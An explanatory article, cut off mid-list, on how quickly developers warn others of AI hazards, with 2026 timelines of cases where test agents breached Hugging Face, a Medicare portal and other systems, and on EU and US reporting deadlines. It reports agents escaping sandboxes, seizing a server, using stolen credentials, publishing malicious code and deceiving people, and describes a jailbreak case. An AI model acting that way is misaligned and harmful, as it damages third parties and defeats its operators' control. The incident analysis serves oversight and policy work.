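# Rapid-alert channels for newly identified AI hazards among developers and regulators

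## What an AI hazard alert is

An AI hazard alert is a fast, possibly incomplete warning about a newly found danger in an AI system, sent so that others can act on it. The danger may be a capability of the system, a hole in its safeguards, or something it does without being asked. Usually the finder works in one organisation and the people who could act on the warning work in several others, including competitors, government offices, and organisations that have never heard of the system.

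The finder is most often a frontier developer, because its staff run a model before anyone outside can. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outside evaluators, such as academics and specialist testing groups, also test models and sometimes find what the developer missed. Government institutes do similar work and write guidance. The American one is CAISSI, a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that was called CAISI until autumn 2026. Regulators have legal powers that the institutes mostly lack. In the European Union, the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. The other parties are the organisations that an AI agent, a model with tools that let it take actions by itself, may affect. These can include a town council that has never bought an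 AI product, because an agent can reach its website.

People who design reporting schemes were slow to notice that last group. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, described safety information flowing among developers, governments and independent experts, with no place for those an AI system might harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes users and victims, but as people who send reports. In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test agents. One practice covers coordinating with affected parties and is separate from those on notifying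 government and informing the public. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argued that the agencies' playbook still leaves victims dangerously exposed.

### Hazard, incident and near miss

An AI hazard is a capability, flaw or behaviour of an AI system that could plausibly cause serious harm, whether or not harm has occurred. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system has caused harm or crossed a boundary that someone set for it. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable risk of an incident but did not become one.

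The line between hazard and incident comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, whose experts deliberated for more than 18 months, by the count in its explainer *Name it to tame it*. In the resulting paper, Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, sorted events by whether harm had actually happened. An incident leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

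- injury to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

A hazard "could plausibly lead to" any of the same four harms, and near misses count as hazards. Perset and Aranda also define a higher grade, the serious hazard, for cases where the plausible outcome is, for example, a death or an irreversible disruption of infrastructure. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) kept the two basic definitions in the common reporting form they built in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. Urgent alerts are mainly for serious hazards, not for problems like a chatbot that might misquote a train fare.

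If an incident requires harm, an agent that leaves its test environment, looks around and breaks nothing has not caused one. American thinking still had this gap in May 2026. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, proposed one category for attacks on AI systems and another for harm that AI systems cause, and a harmless escape fits neither.

Five months later the three agencies filled this gap with the term "SI control incident". (The US administration has called AI "super intelligence", or SI, since autumn 2026.) In such an incident, an agent does something significant and "uninstructed" that defeats the rules or safeguards its operator set to keep it to its task or under human control. The incident counts even if it affects no one outside the company. NIST, NSA and CISA explain that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas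 a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident, though one event can be both.

The word "uninstructed" also narrows the definition. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. That distinction is useful to an engineer who has to repair the agent, but on the first day it makes little difference to the organisation whose server the agent has just entered. A working definition of an AI incident therefore needs to include both the harm and the crossed boundary.

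### Sharing, reporting, response and disclosure

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is the industry body through which several frontier developers share safety information confidentially. In May 2026 its members were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That month it published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief on three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority that an event meeting a set definition has occurred. Incident response is containing an incident and recovering from it. The table below shows the FMF's comparison of these activities on four dimensions, with a last column added here for hazard alerts.

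| | Information sharing (FMF) | Incident reporting (FMF) | Incident response (FMF) | Hazard alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a defined window | Real time, once someone has identified an incident | Hours or days after discovery, with or without an incident |
| Direction | Many directions | One direction, typically industry to authority | Depends on context | Outward from the finder, then onward through whoever receives it |
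| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair | Protective action by others |
| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators, oversight bodies | Internal teams, affected parties | Anyone able to act on the warning |

An urgent warning about a hazard that has not yet caused an incident is closest to information sharing. Incident reporting requires a qualifying event, and incident response requires something to contain. The FMF treats near misses and other early signals as information sharing, partly because it fears that broad mandatory triggers would bury the important reports and discourage candour. It gives the example of a developer that briefs an agency on a novel capability. However, it describes sharing as ongoing and reciprocal, with no defined trigger, whereas a warning starts from a particular discovery and loses value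 by the day. A company could send an urgent warning through a sharing channel, but information sharing carries no obligation to do so by a deadline.

The FMF also cautions against setting reporting deadlines as if the root-cause analysis were already finished, since this produces premature and unreliable reports. That objection is fair against demanding a full report in a day, but much weaker against an alert, which can be a few lines stating what the finder saw, on which system, and what remains unknown. Sending a short early warning first, with fuller reports due later, is called staged notice.

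Unlike an alert, public disclosure, which the FMF's comparison leaves out, reaches everyone, including attackers. Until developers fix the flaw, attackers can use a detailed account of how to bypass a model's safeguards to do it themselves. Kolt and colleagues list misuse of reported information among the risks of any reporting scheme, even a closed one. In practice, though, publication has often had to serve as the alert. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, notes that the public learned of that summer's incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, the firms their agents had breached, and government evaluators.

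### Four invented cases

Suppose a developer's testers find that a model due for release next month can break into well-defended software that defeated every earlier model. The model stayed inside its test environment and did what the testers asked. This is a hazard, but not an incident or even a near miss, because nothing came close to going wrong. If alerts were sent only after incidents, no one would be warned. But the maintainers of that kind of software could use the warning, as could government cyber agencies and any rival whose next model may reach the same level. The FMF's members have agreed to share information on "capabilities of concern", which would cover rivals that belong to the FMF but not the software maintainers.

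A university researcher discovers a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards on four companies' models. This is also a hazard, in this case a flaw in the models. The researcher can't fix it, and each company can fix only its own model, so the alert has to reach all four quickly and without publicity. If a criminal finds the jailbreak first and uses it to do damage, that is an AI incident. It is not a control incident as the US agencies define it, because a person directed the models, so a channel that carried only control incidents would miss it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that the White House's new AI task force has taken a wider remit that includes jailbreaks.

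In the next case, a developer tells an agent to practise on a copy of a city's parking-permit site. The copy fails to load, so the agent finds the real site and files applications there. (In a very similar case in 2026, an Anthropic test model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.) This is an incident because the agent crossed a boundary, although that is arguable under the OECD's definition, since a few junk applications may harm nobody. The city needs to hear first, because its clerks may be working from false records. Other developers who run similar tests need to hear, in a separate message, that an agent unable to reach its practice site may look for the real one.

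If a monitor had cut the connection just before the agent submitted the form, the event would have been a near miss. The agent would have behaved the same way up to that point, and other developers would have just as much to learn from it. The Frontier Model Forum would leave sharing such events voluntary, while GovAI recommends including near misses in mandatory reporting. However, if the agent had to get round a network restriction to reach the real site, it had arguably already compromised a security measure, and the event could be a control incident under the agencies' definition even if the form was never submitted.

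These labels are a poor guide to urgency. The new attack capability involves no event, yet a week's delay may do the most harm in that case.

### Ad hoc notice and standing systems

A standing rapid-alert system is a permanent channel that settles in advance most of what the sender of an ad hoc notice decides case by case, namely whom to tell, what to say and when. It has a named recipient, a trigger, a time limit and a relay rule.

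A named recipient is a specific, staffed desk, not "the government" in general. The trigger is the condition that starts the duty, or the agreed practice, of giving notice, and the four cases show how important it is whether the trigger covers hazards or only incidents. A time limit needs a defined starting point. Hoefer recounts a 2026 case in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected it in late September, and the police found out in early October. They complained of a delay of roughly two months. Most of that delay came before detection, so a limit that ran from detection would not have prevented it.

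The relay rule governs how the first recipient passes the alert to others who need it. Cybersecurity uses a simple label on each document to set how widely recipients may share it. The US agencies marked their own October practices "TLP:CLEAR", which lets recipients share them without restriction. Stricter labels limit who may receive a document.

Many real arrangements have only some of the four. The FMF's agreement names its recipients and the subjects it covers, but the May 2026 brief mentions no deadline, and the FMF said in slides from the same month that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. In their October practices, the agencies ask companies to share information on control incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices are voluntary, but they specify recipients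 and a trigger. How the information should then be passed on was still unsettled on 2 November 2026, when NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed incident information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

The White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, set a trigger for reports and demanded speed before it had a working channel for them. On 9 October 2026 it declared that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately, as a national security obligation. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reported that the statement named no penalties or means of enforcement. The task force assigned an official to design the reporting process only some days later. On 17 October its head, Jay Clayton, was still describing mandatory reporting as under consideration,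 according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026) summarised press reports that Australia's government was planning, at the start of October 2026, to require notice of rogue-agent incidents to the affected organisation and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The EU has a legal duty to give notice and an authority to receive it, but GovAI found no requirement there that developers routinely share the lessons across the industry. Designers seem to leave out the relay rule more often than any other feature.

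### How speed became a public question

In 2023 leading developers promised the US government that they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations and would support outsiders who look for vulnerabilities. When Kolt and colleagues wrote in 2024, it was still an open question how soon a company should disclose what it finds. FMF members signed their voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025, and legal duties to report followed in the EU and California. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, while California officials said the event fell below the state's threshold for a mandatory report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, judged the incident reportable under EU law but warned that future ones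 may not be. In Australia, OpenAI apologised for unauthorised access and for telling the government late. On 4 October President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force and gave it 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to make its recommendations. Clayton named a timely reporting process as one of its central priorities.

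## How long notice took in the known cases

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counted ten days from the start of the intrusion to OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* gave five days, from Hugging Face's announcement that an unknown AI agent had attacked it to OpenAI's announcement that the agent was its own. The dates in OpenAI's technical report that August give one day, from the alert that started its investigation to its message to Hugging Face. All three figures are right, but they differ because the reporting time depends on which events are chosen as its start and end.

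The time between an event and public knowledge of it divides into stages:

- Detection runs from the event until someone notices it.
- Attribution runs from noticing that something is wrong until someone knows whose system did it, and to whom.
- Notification runs from that knowledge until the first message to the affected party. An authority may hear before, after or at the same time.
- Relay runs from the first recipient to the others who need the message.
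- Publication ends the sequence, when anyone can read about the event.

The stages don't always come in this order. Hugging Face went public before anyone knew whose agents had attacked it.

The relevant interval depends on who is asking. For an organisation whose systems an agent has entered, it is the total time from entry to notice, because the organisation's logs expire. Parnes puts the typical retention period for logs at 90 days, so a notice that arrives after 84 days, as one did in Australia, leaves less than a week to save them. Someone judging a developer's candour should count only from the day the developer knew. Hoefer sees at least three different intervals in the Philadelphia police case alone.

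### Tracing the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the attack on Hugging Face. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server that supplies software packages. OpenAI took the server offline that day, fixed the problems it had found, and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July agents were on the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

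OpenAI did alert one outside company quickly. On 6 July it told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw that the agents had exploited, but that message was about the product rather than the agents. A warning about the agents, sent the same day to sites they might seek out, could have reached Hugging Face five days before the attack. It would have been a poor warning, because OpenAI's incident responders did not yet understand that the agents were coordinating, but they did know that agents in a test had taken over a server. OpenAI has since conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

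Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week, removed the attacker and notified law enforcement. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack, but not which model drove it or who was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI got in touch, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. On either date, the two companies were discussing the attack several days before they realised that one of them had caused it.

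On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, this time because agents were attacking the company's own infrastructure. The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to change them. Hugging Face replied that it had already changed two of them because its attacker had taken them. It had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison points out that OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible for the attack.

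Attribution therefore took about a day from the decisive alert, and notification took almost no time, since Hugging Face learned the news in the same conversation that established the link. No developer went from detection to notice faster in the cases where both dates are known. The speed was partly luck, because OpenAI had written about stolen credentials, and if the agents had left none behind, the two companies might have kept investigating separately for some time. Hugging Face waited 15 days if the count starts on 5 July, when OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a server.

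OpenAI made its first public statement on 21 July. In an update a week later, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. It said it would continue to notify the owners of such services. Some owners may have read about the incident before learning that it affected them.

### Anthropic's late discoveries

OpenAI's public statement also alerted a competitor. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day. The review covered 141,006 test runs, and by 24 July Anthropic had identified three organisations whose systems its models had entered without permission. On Monday 27 July it notified the three organisations and Irregular,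 the outside firm whose test environment the models had been using. It published its account on 30 July.

The earliest of these events happened in April. Anthropic doesn't give the exact day, but counting from April 30, detection took at least 85 days. The notice took three days, two of which were a weekend.

The search was quick once it began, but three months passed before it did. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the test machines connected, and neither company knew. Anthropic concedes that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both companies could have read the transcripts more thoroughly. The affected organisations were unlikely to raise the alarm, since the two that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

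Even when notification takes only three days, it can be unclear when it ended. On 30 July Anthropic was still trying to reach the third organisation, so "notified" may mean only that a company has sent a message. One of the models had also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, which was one of the three organisations. Anthropic also informed PyPI, the public registry where the package appeared. In its account, Anthropic does not mention contacting the owners of the other 14 systems.

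The July search covered cybersecurity evaluations. Five days before the search began, a different kind of test had gone wrong. At 11.27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police through their website on unsolved murders, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts or buying anything, but not submitting forms.

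According to a police statement reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, told the department on 7 October and met its officials the next day. Detection took 72 days, and notification took another nine. The tip had gone into the spam folder, and the department didn't know about it until Anthropic called. The police complaint quoted in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) covers both stages together.

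Nine days still seems long for a message that needed so little investigation, since Anthropic had the text of the tip, the date and the name of the website. The police heard about the tip on 7 October, the US State Department heard about the visa forms on 8 October, and Anthropic published a report on both kinds of event on 9 October. That sequence suggests the company may have timed its notices to the report instead of sending each one as soon as it could.

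Less is known about the visa case. Aydogan dates one application to May and the other 19 to August, but does not say when Anthropic noticed them. By 8 October, the August applications were between 38 and 68 days old, and the May application was more than four months old. If someone had caught the May application immediately, Anthropic might have prevented the other 19.

### Services Australia and the decision to notify

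The longest known gap between a developer learning of an incident and reporting it comes from Australia. An OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. Two dates in the chronology below come from other reports. All dates are in Australian time.

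- 19 June, between 4 and 5 a.m.: The agent, which has a research task about medical spending, breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data.
- 12 August: By this date OpenAI's security team has documented the event internally.
- 10 September, 2.42 a.m.: OpenAI emails Services Australia, at an address where members of the public can report security problems.
- 11 September, 2.12 p.m.: The agency's security staff find the email in their daily sweep of the inbox.
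- 14 September: After a weekend, they begin to check whether the flaw is real.
- 15 September: The agency reports the matter to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.
- 19 September: Nine days after the email, the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute have heard.
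- 24 September: Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public, as News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reported.

Detection took up to 54 days, and the decision to notify took at least 29. Even here detection was the longer stage, but 29 days is more than twice the combined notification time in the Hugging Face case, the three Anthropic breaches and the Philadelphia case. From 12 August at the latest, the only remaining delay was in deciding to notify.

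Detection took as long as it did because OpenAI found the break-in while searching billions of old training and evaluation runs, a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that by early October the company was spending more than US$500,000 a day on this work and using about 7,000 graphics processors to search some 50 petabytes of data. The search does not explain the 29-day delay after it had found something. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company had wanted more of the facts first.

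There was at least one chance to mention the breach in person. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, 20 days into the 29-day period. The breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report based on Guardian Australia's coverage.

There were further delays after OpenAI sent the email. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, admitted that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" and mentioned further down that a model had read internal files and created a small test file on the server. Staff handled the email as a vulnerability report, and on 14 September the agency's security chief told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". Staff might have escalated the email faster if it had opened by saying that an AI agent had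 entered the server in June. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the agency might never have found out without the email.

Because the affected party was itself a government agency, one email could seem to notify both the victim and the authorities, but the people responsible for national cybersecurity relied on the agency to pass the notice on. The delay was 83 days until OpenAI sent the email, 88 until the Cyber Security Centre was told, 92 until the prime minister's office was told and 97 until the public announcement. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which covers the review that the breach prompted, says OpenAI notified the government in "mid-September", which fits the Cyber Security Centre's date better than the email's.

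The usual figure of 84 days counts from the US date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. The break-in happened on 18 June in the United States, when it was already 19 June in Australia. The email arrived on 10 September in Australia, when it was still 9 September in California. Using either country's dates throughout gives 83 days. One day hardly matters over three months, but it would matter a great deal under a time limit of 24 or 72 hours.

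### OpenAI's apology and promises

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September (29 September in Australia), OpenAI publicly apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it had handled its response. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), OpenAI accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation.

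Besides Medicare, the apology covered three other organisations whose systems OpenAI's models had accessed, according to A News: the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, the Victorian Department of Health and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI said it had tightened network restrictions and monitoring. It offered the affected agencies technical support and promised a task force with independent experts, partly to improve coordination between AI developers and governments.

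Kwon went further before the parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, in effect promising staged notice. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), his commitments included notifying the relevant parties immediately, updating them regularly, monitoring the training of new models more closely, and reviewing agents' testing back to November 2025. He told the committee that it was better to inform people "even with partial information", and that the company had to use the right channels so that several parts of government would hear.

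Immediate notice would have removed most of the 29 days but none of the 54. The review of old tests and the closer monitoring address detection, but the commitments that The Straits Times reported include no target for how soon OpenAI should detect an event. A developer could therefore meet its commitment on notification and still tell an agency about a break-in months after it happened.

On 16 September, six days after the email to Services Australia, OpenAI published a framework for reporting cases in which its models misbehave, together with six reports. Tom's Hardware noted that none of them appeared to concern Medicare. Under the framework, cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", where OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Some delay is reasonable when the flaw in the other party's system has not been fixed, but it means the public waits longest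 to learn about cases that involve outsiders.

### Google's Gemini and other cases

In May 2026, Google's Gemini broke into three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Parnes writes that Google took roughly four months to confirm this. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

Both counts seem to end when Google confirmed the break-ins. Parnes counts from the event. Fischer and Presta probably count from the day Google found out, since they write that it "waited", which implies that it already knew. If both are right, the confirmation came around September and Google had known since about July. Google would then have taken roughly two months to detect the break-ins and another two to go public. The two-month figure leaves out the time before detection, and a reader who saw only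 the four-month figure might think Google had withheld the news throughout.

Neither figure measures how quickly Google notified the three companies. Both would be the same whether Google told them on the day it found out or much later. The outside lab also adds a step, because it may have noticed the problem before Google did. Anthropic's arrangement with Irregular had the same extra step.

The UK's AI Security Institute was much quicker to publish. It ran its tests from 25 to 28 July and reported on them a week later, on 4 August. According to Liu and Gold's CNN report, carried by KRDO, agents in 10 of 122 runs took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Most of those runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute told CNN it had never before seen deception this severe aimed at a real person without prompting, but it found no evidence of real-world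 harm. It had deliberately given the models internet access to study them, so it had good reason to read the records straight away. That probably explains much of why it was faster than companies that believed their tests were sealed off.

The oldest case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which people it linked to the Chinese state used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days, while still working out the extent of the operation, it banned accounts, notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities. It published its account on 13 November, two months after detection, but some of the people who most needed to know had heard within days. The case involved outside attackers misusing a product, a situation that technology companies have handled for years.

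### The dates side by side

The table lists the dated cases. A dash marks a date missing from the accounts described above. In the second-to-last column, the first number is the days from event to detection, and the second is the days from detection to first notice.

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Affected party heard | Authority heard | Public heard | Days | Dates from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
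| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 19 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 8, then 1 | OpenAI; Hugging Face |
| Anthropic models and three organisations | From April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July | – | 30 July | 85 or more for the earliest, then 3 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agent and Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | 15 September | 24 September | Up to 54, then 29 or more | Information Age; Tom's Hardware; A News |
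| Anthropic model and Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 7 October (the police) | 9 October | 72, then 9 | Hindustan Times |
| Anthropic model and visa forms | May and August 2026 | – | 8 October | 8 October (the State Department) | 9 October | – | Aydogan |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | May 2026 | – | – | – | About September | – | Parnes |
| UK institute's test runs | 25–28 July 2026 | – | – | The finder is a government body | 4 August | – | Liu and Gold, for publication |
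| Espionage campaign using Claude | – | Mid-September 2025 | Within about ten days | Within about ten days | 13 November 2025 | –, then about 10 or fewer | Anthropic's report of November 2025 |

In all four cases for which both times are available, detection took longer than notification, usually much longer. A rule that only made developers report faster after detection would have shortened the total delay by about a third in the Medicare case and by very little in the others.

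Hugging Face is also the only affected organisation here known to have noticed the intrusion on its own. Services Australia, the Philadelphia police and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered learned of theirs from the developer. Hugging Face builds AI systems and used them to find the attack. An ordinary agency or company is less likely to detect an intrusion, so it depends more on someone telling it.

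### Gaps in the record

Only incidents that became known can appear in the table, and most known ones lack public dates. Parnes counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. He thinks the true number is probably above 80, and that about half of the incidents reached an outside party. Meta has no row because he dates none of its cases. OpenAI alone had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide by 6 October, according to Information Age. Too few of the cases are dated to calculate a reliable average notice time.

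The known cases are probably unrepresentative too. Detection looks faster than it is because they exclude break-ins that nobody has found yet, which have already gone undetected for longer than some of those in the table. They would also exclude any prompt private notice that satisfied everyone, since no one would have had a reason to publish, so notification looks slower than it is.

Several detection times also depend on the date of the Hugging Face attack, which prompted both OpenAI and Anthropic to search their old records. The date of an event in April or June therefore had little influence on when they found it. Because developers were not looking for such events at the time, the figures from summer 2026 would be a poor basis for predicting detection times at companies that now monitor their tests continuously, which may detect the next event within hours.

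The internal dates come from the companies. OpenAI commissioned two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The alert of 19 July and the message of 20 July fall outside that period. In Australia, the government's emails confirm what happened from 10 September onwards, but the date on which OpenAI first knew comes from OpenAI. The Philadelphia police likewise got the date of 28 September from Anthropic. A company that wanted to appear prompt could say it "discovered" an event at a late point, such as the end of an internal review, and outsiders would find this hard to check.

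Finally, every row concerns an event. Nobody publishes a count of the hazards that developers share privately, through the Frontier Model Forum or directly with a government institute, so there is no way to tell how quickly such warnings usually travel. One example is OpenAI's message to JFrog on 6 July, which concerned a flaw in ordinary software and went out a day after OpenAI's responders discovered that agents had taken over the server.

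## What event starts a duty to report, and how soon it is due

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare break-in by 12 August 2026, but the company did not write to Services Australia until 10 September. A legal deadline might have shortened that delay, though only if the rule covered this kind of event and the reporting period had already begun.

The trigger of a reporting duty has three parts:

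- the event, such as a death, a theft of data or an agent's escape from a test;
- the severity, or how much harm or risk the event has to involve;
- the clock, or what the company has to know before the time limit starts to run.

When a reporting deadline starts to run can matter more than how many days it allows. It may run from discovery, when the company first learns of the event; from reasonable belief, when the company knows enough to think that a reportable event has probably occurred; or only from when the company has established a causal link between its AI system and the harm.

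Under a 72-hour rule that ran from discovery, OpenAI's notice of the Medicare break-in would have been due by 15 August. If the 72 hours ran instead from when OpenAI had established what its agent did, and its internal investigation ended on 8 September (an invented date), the notice would have been due by 11 September. The email of 10 September would have been 26 days late under the first rule and a day early under the second. Neither rule would have limited the time, up to 54 days, that passed before OpenAI found the break-in.

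### Deadlines in the European Union

The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties. The first, in Article 55, applies to companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the EU market. They must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act does not define this period in days. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

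Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

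The list resembles the OECD's four harms, but the word "serious" sets a higher threshold. DLA Piper says that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has complained about the confusion.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025, sets reporting deadlines by type of harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Infrastructure disruptions probably have a shorter deadline than deaths because an outage can spread within hours, while a company may need longer to learn whether its model contributed to a death. Companies may use the Code to show that they comply with Article 55, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness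 in China* (2026), and companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, so a company can't wait for proof. The company first sends a short initial report, then updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

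The other duty, in Article 73, requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report incidents to national authorities. They must report immediately once they have established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The outer limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A long investigation does not extend these limits. If a rule like this had covered the Medicare break-in, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August.

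Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* expected Article 73 to take effect in August 2026. The EU has since postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026), so Article 73's reporting duty will apply to almost no systems until then.

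### Deadlines in the United States

No federal law specifically requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. In September 2026 CNA reported on a federal bill that would require companies to report events such as a model's attempt to evade human oversight. Existing duties come mainly from the states.

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. CNA puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation.

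New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027 and shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours. In the bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, the reporting period began when a developer learned of an incident or of facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred. Legislators later heavily amended other parts of the bill, including its definition of an incident.

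All three states now use the same definition of a critical safety incident, as Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). It has four categories:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
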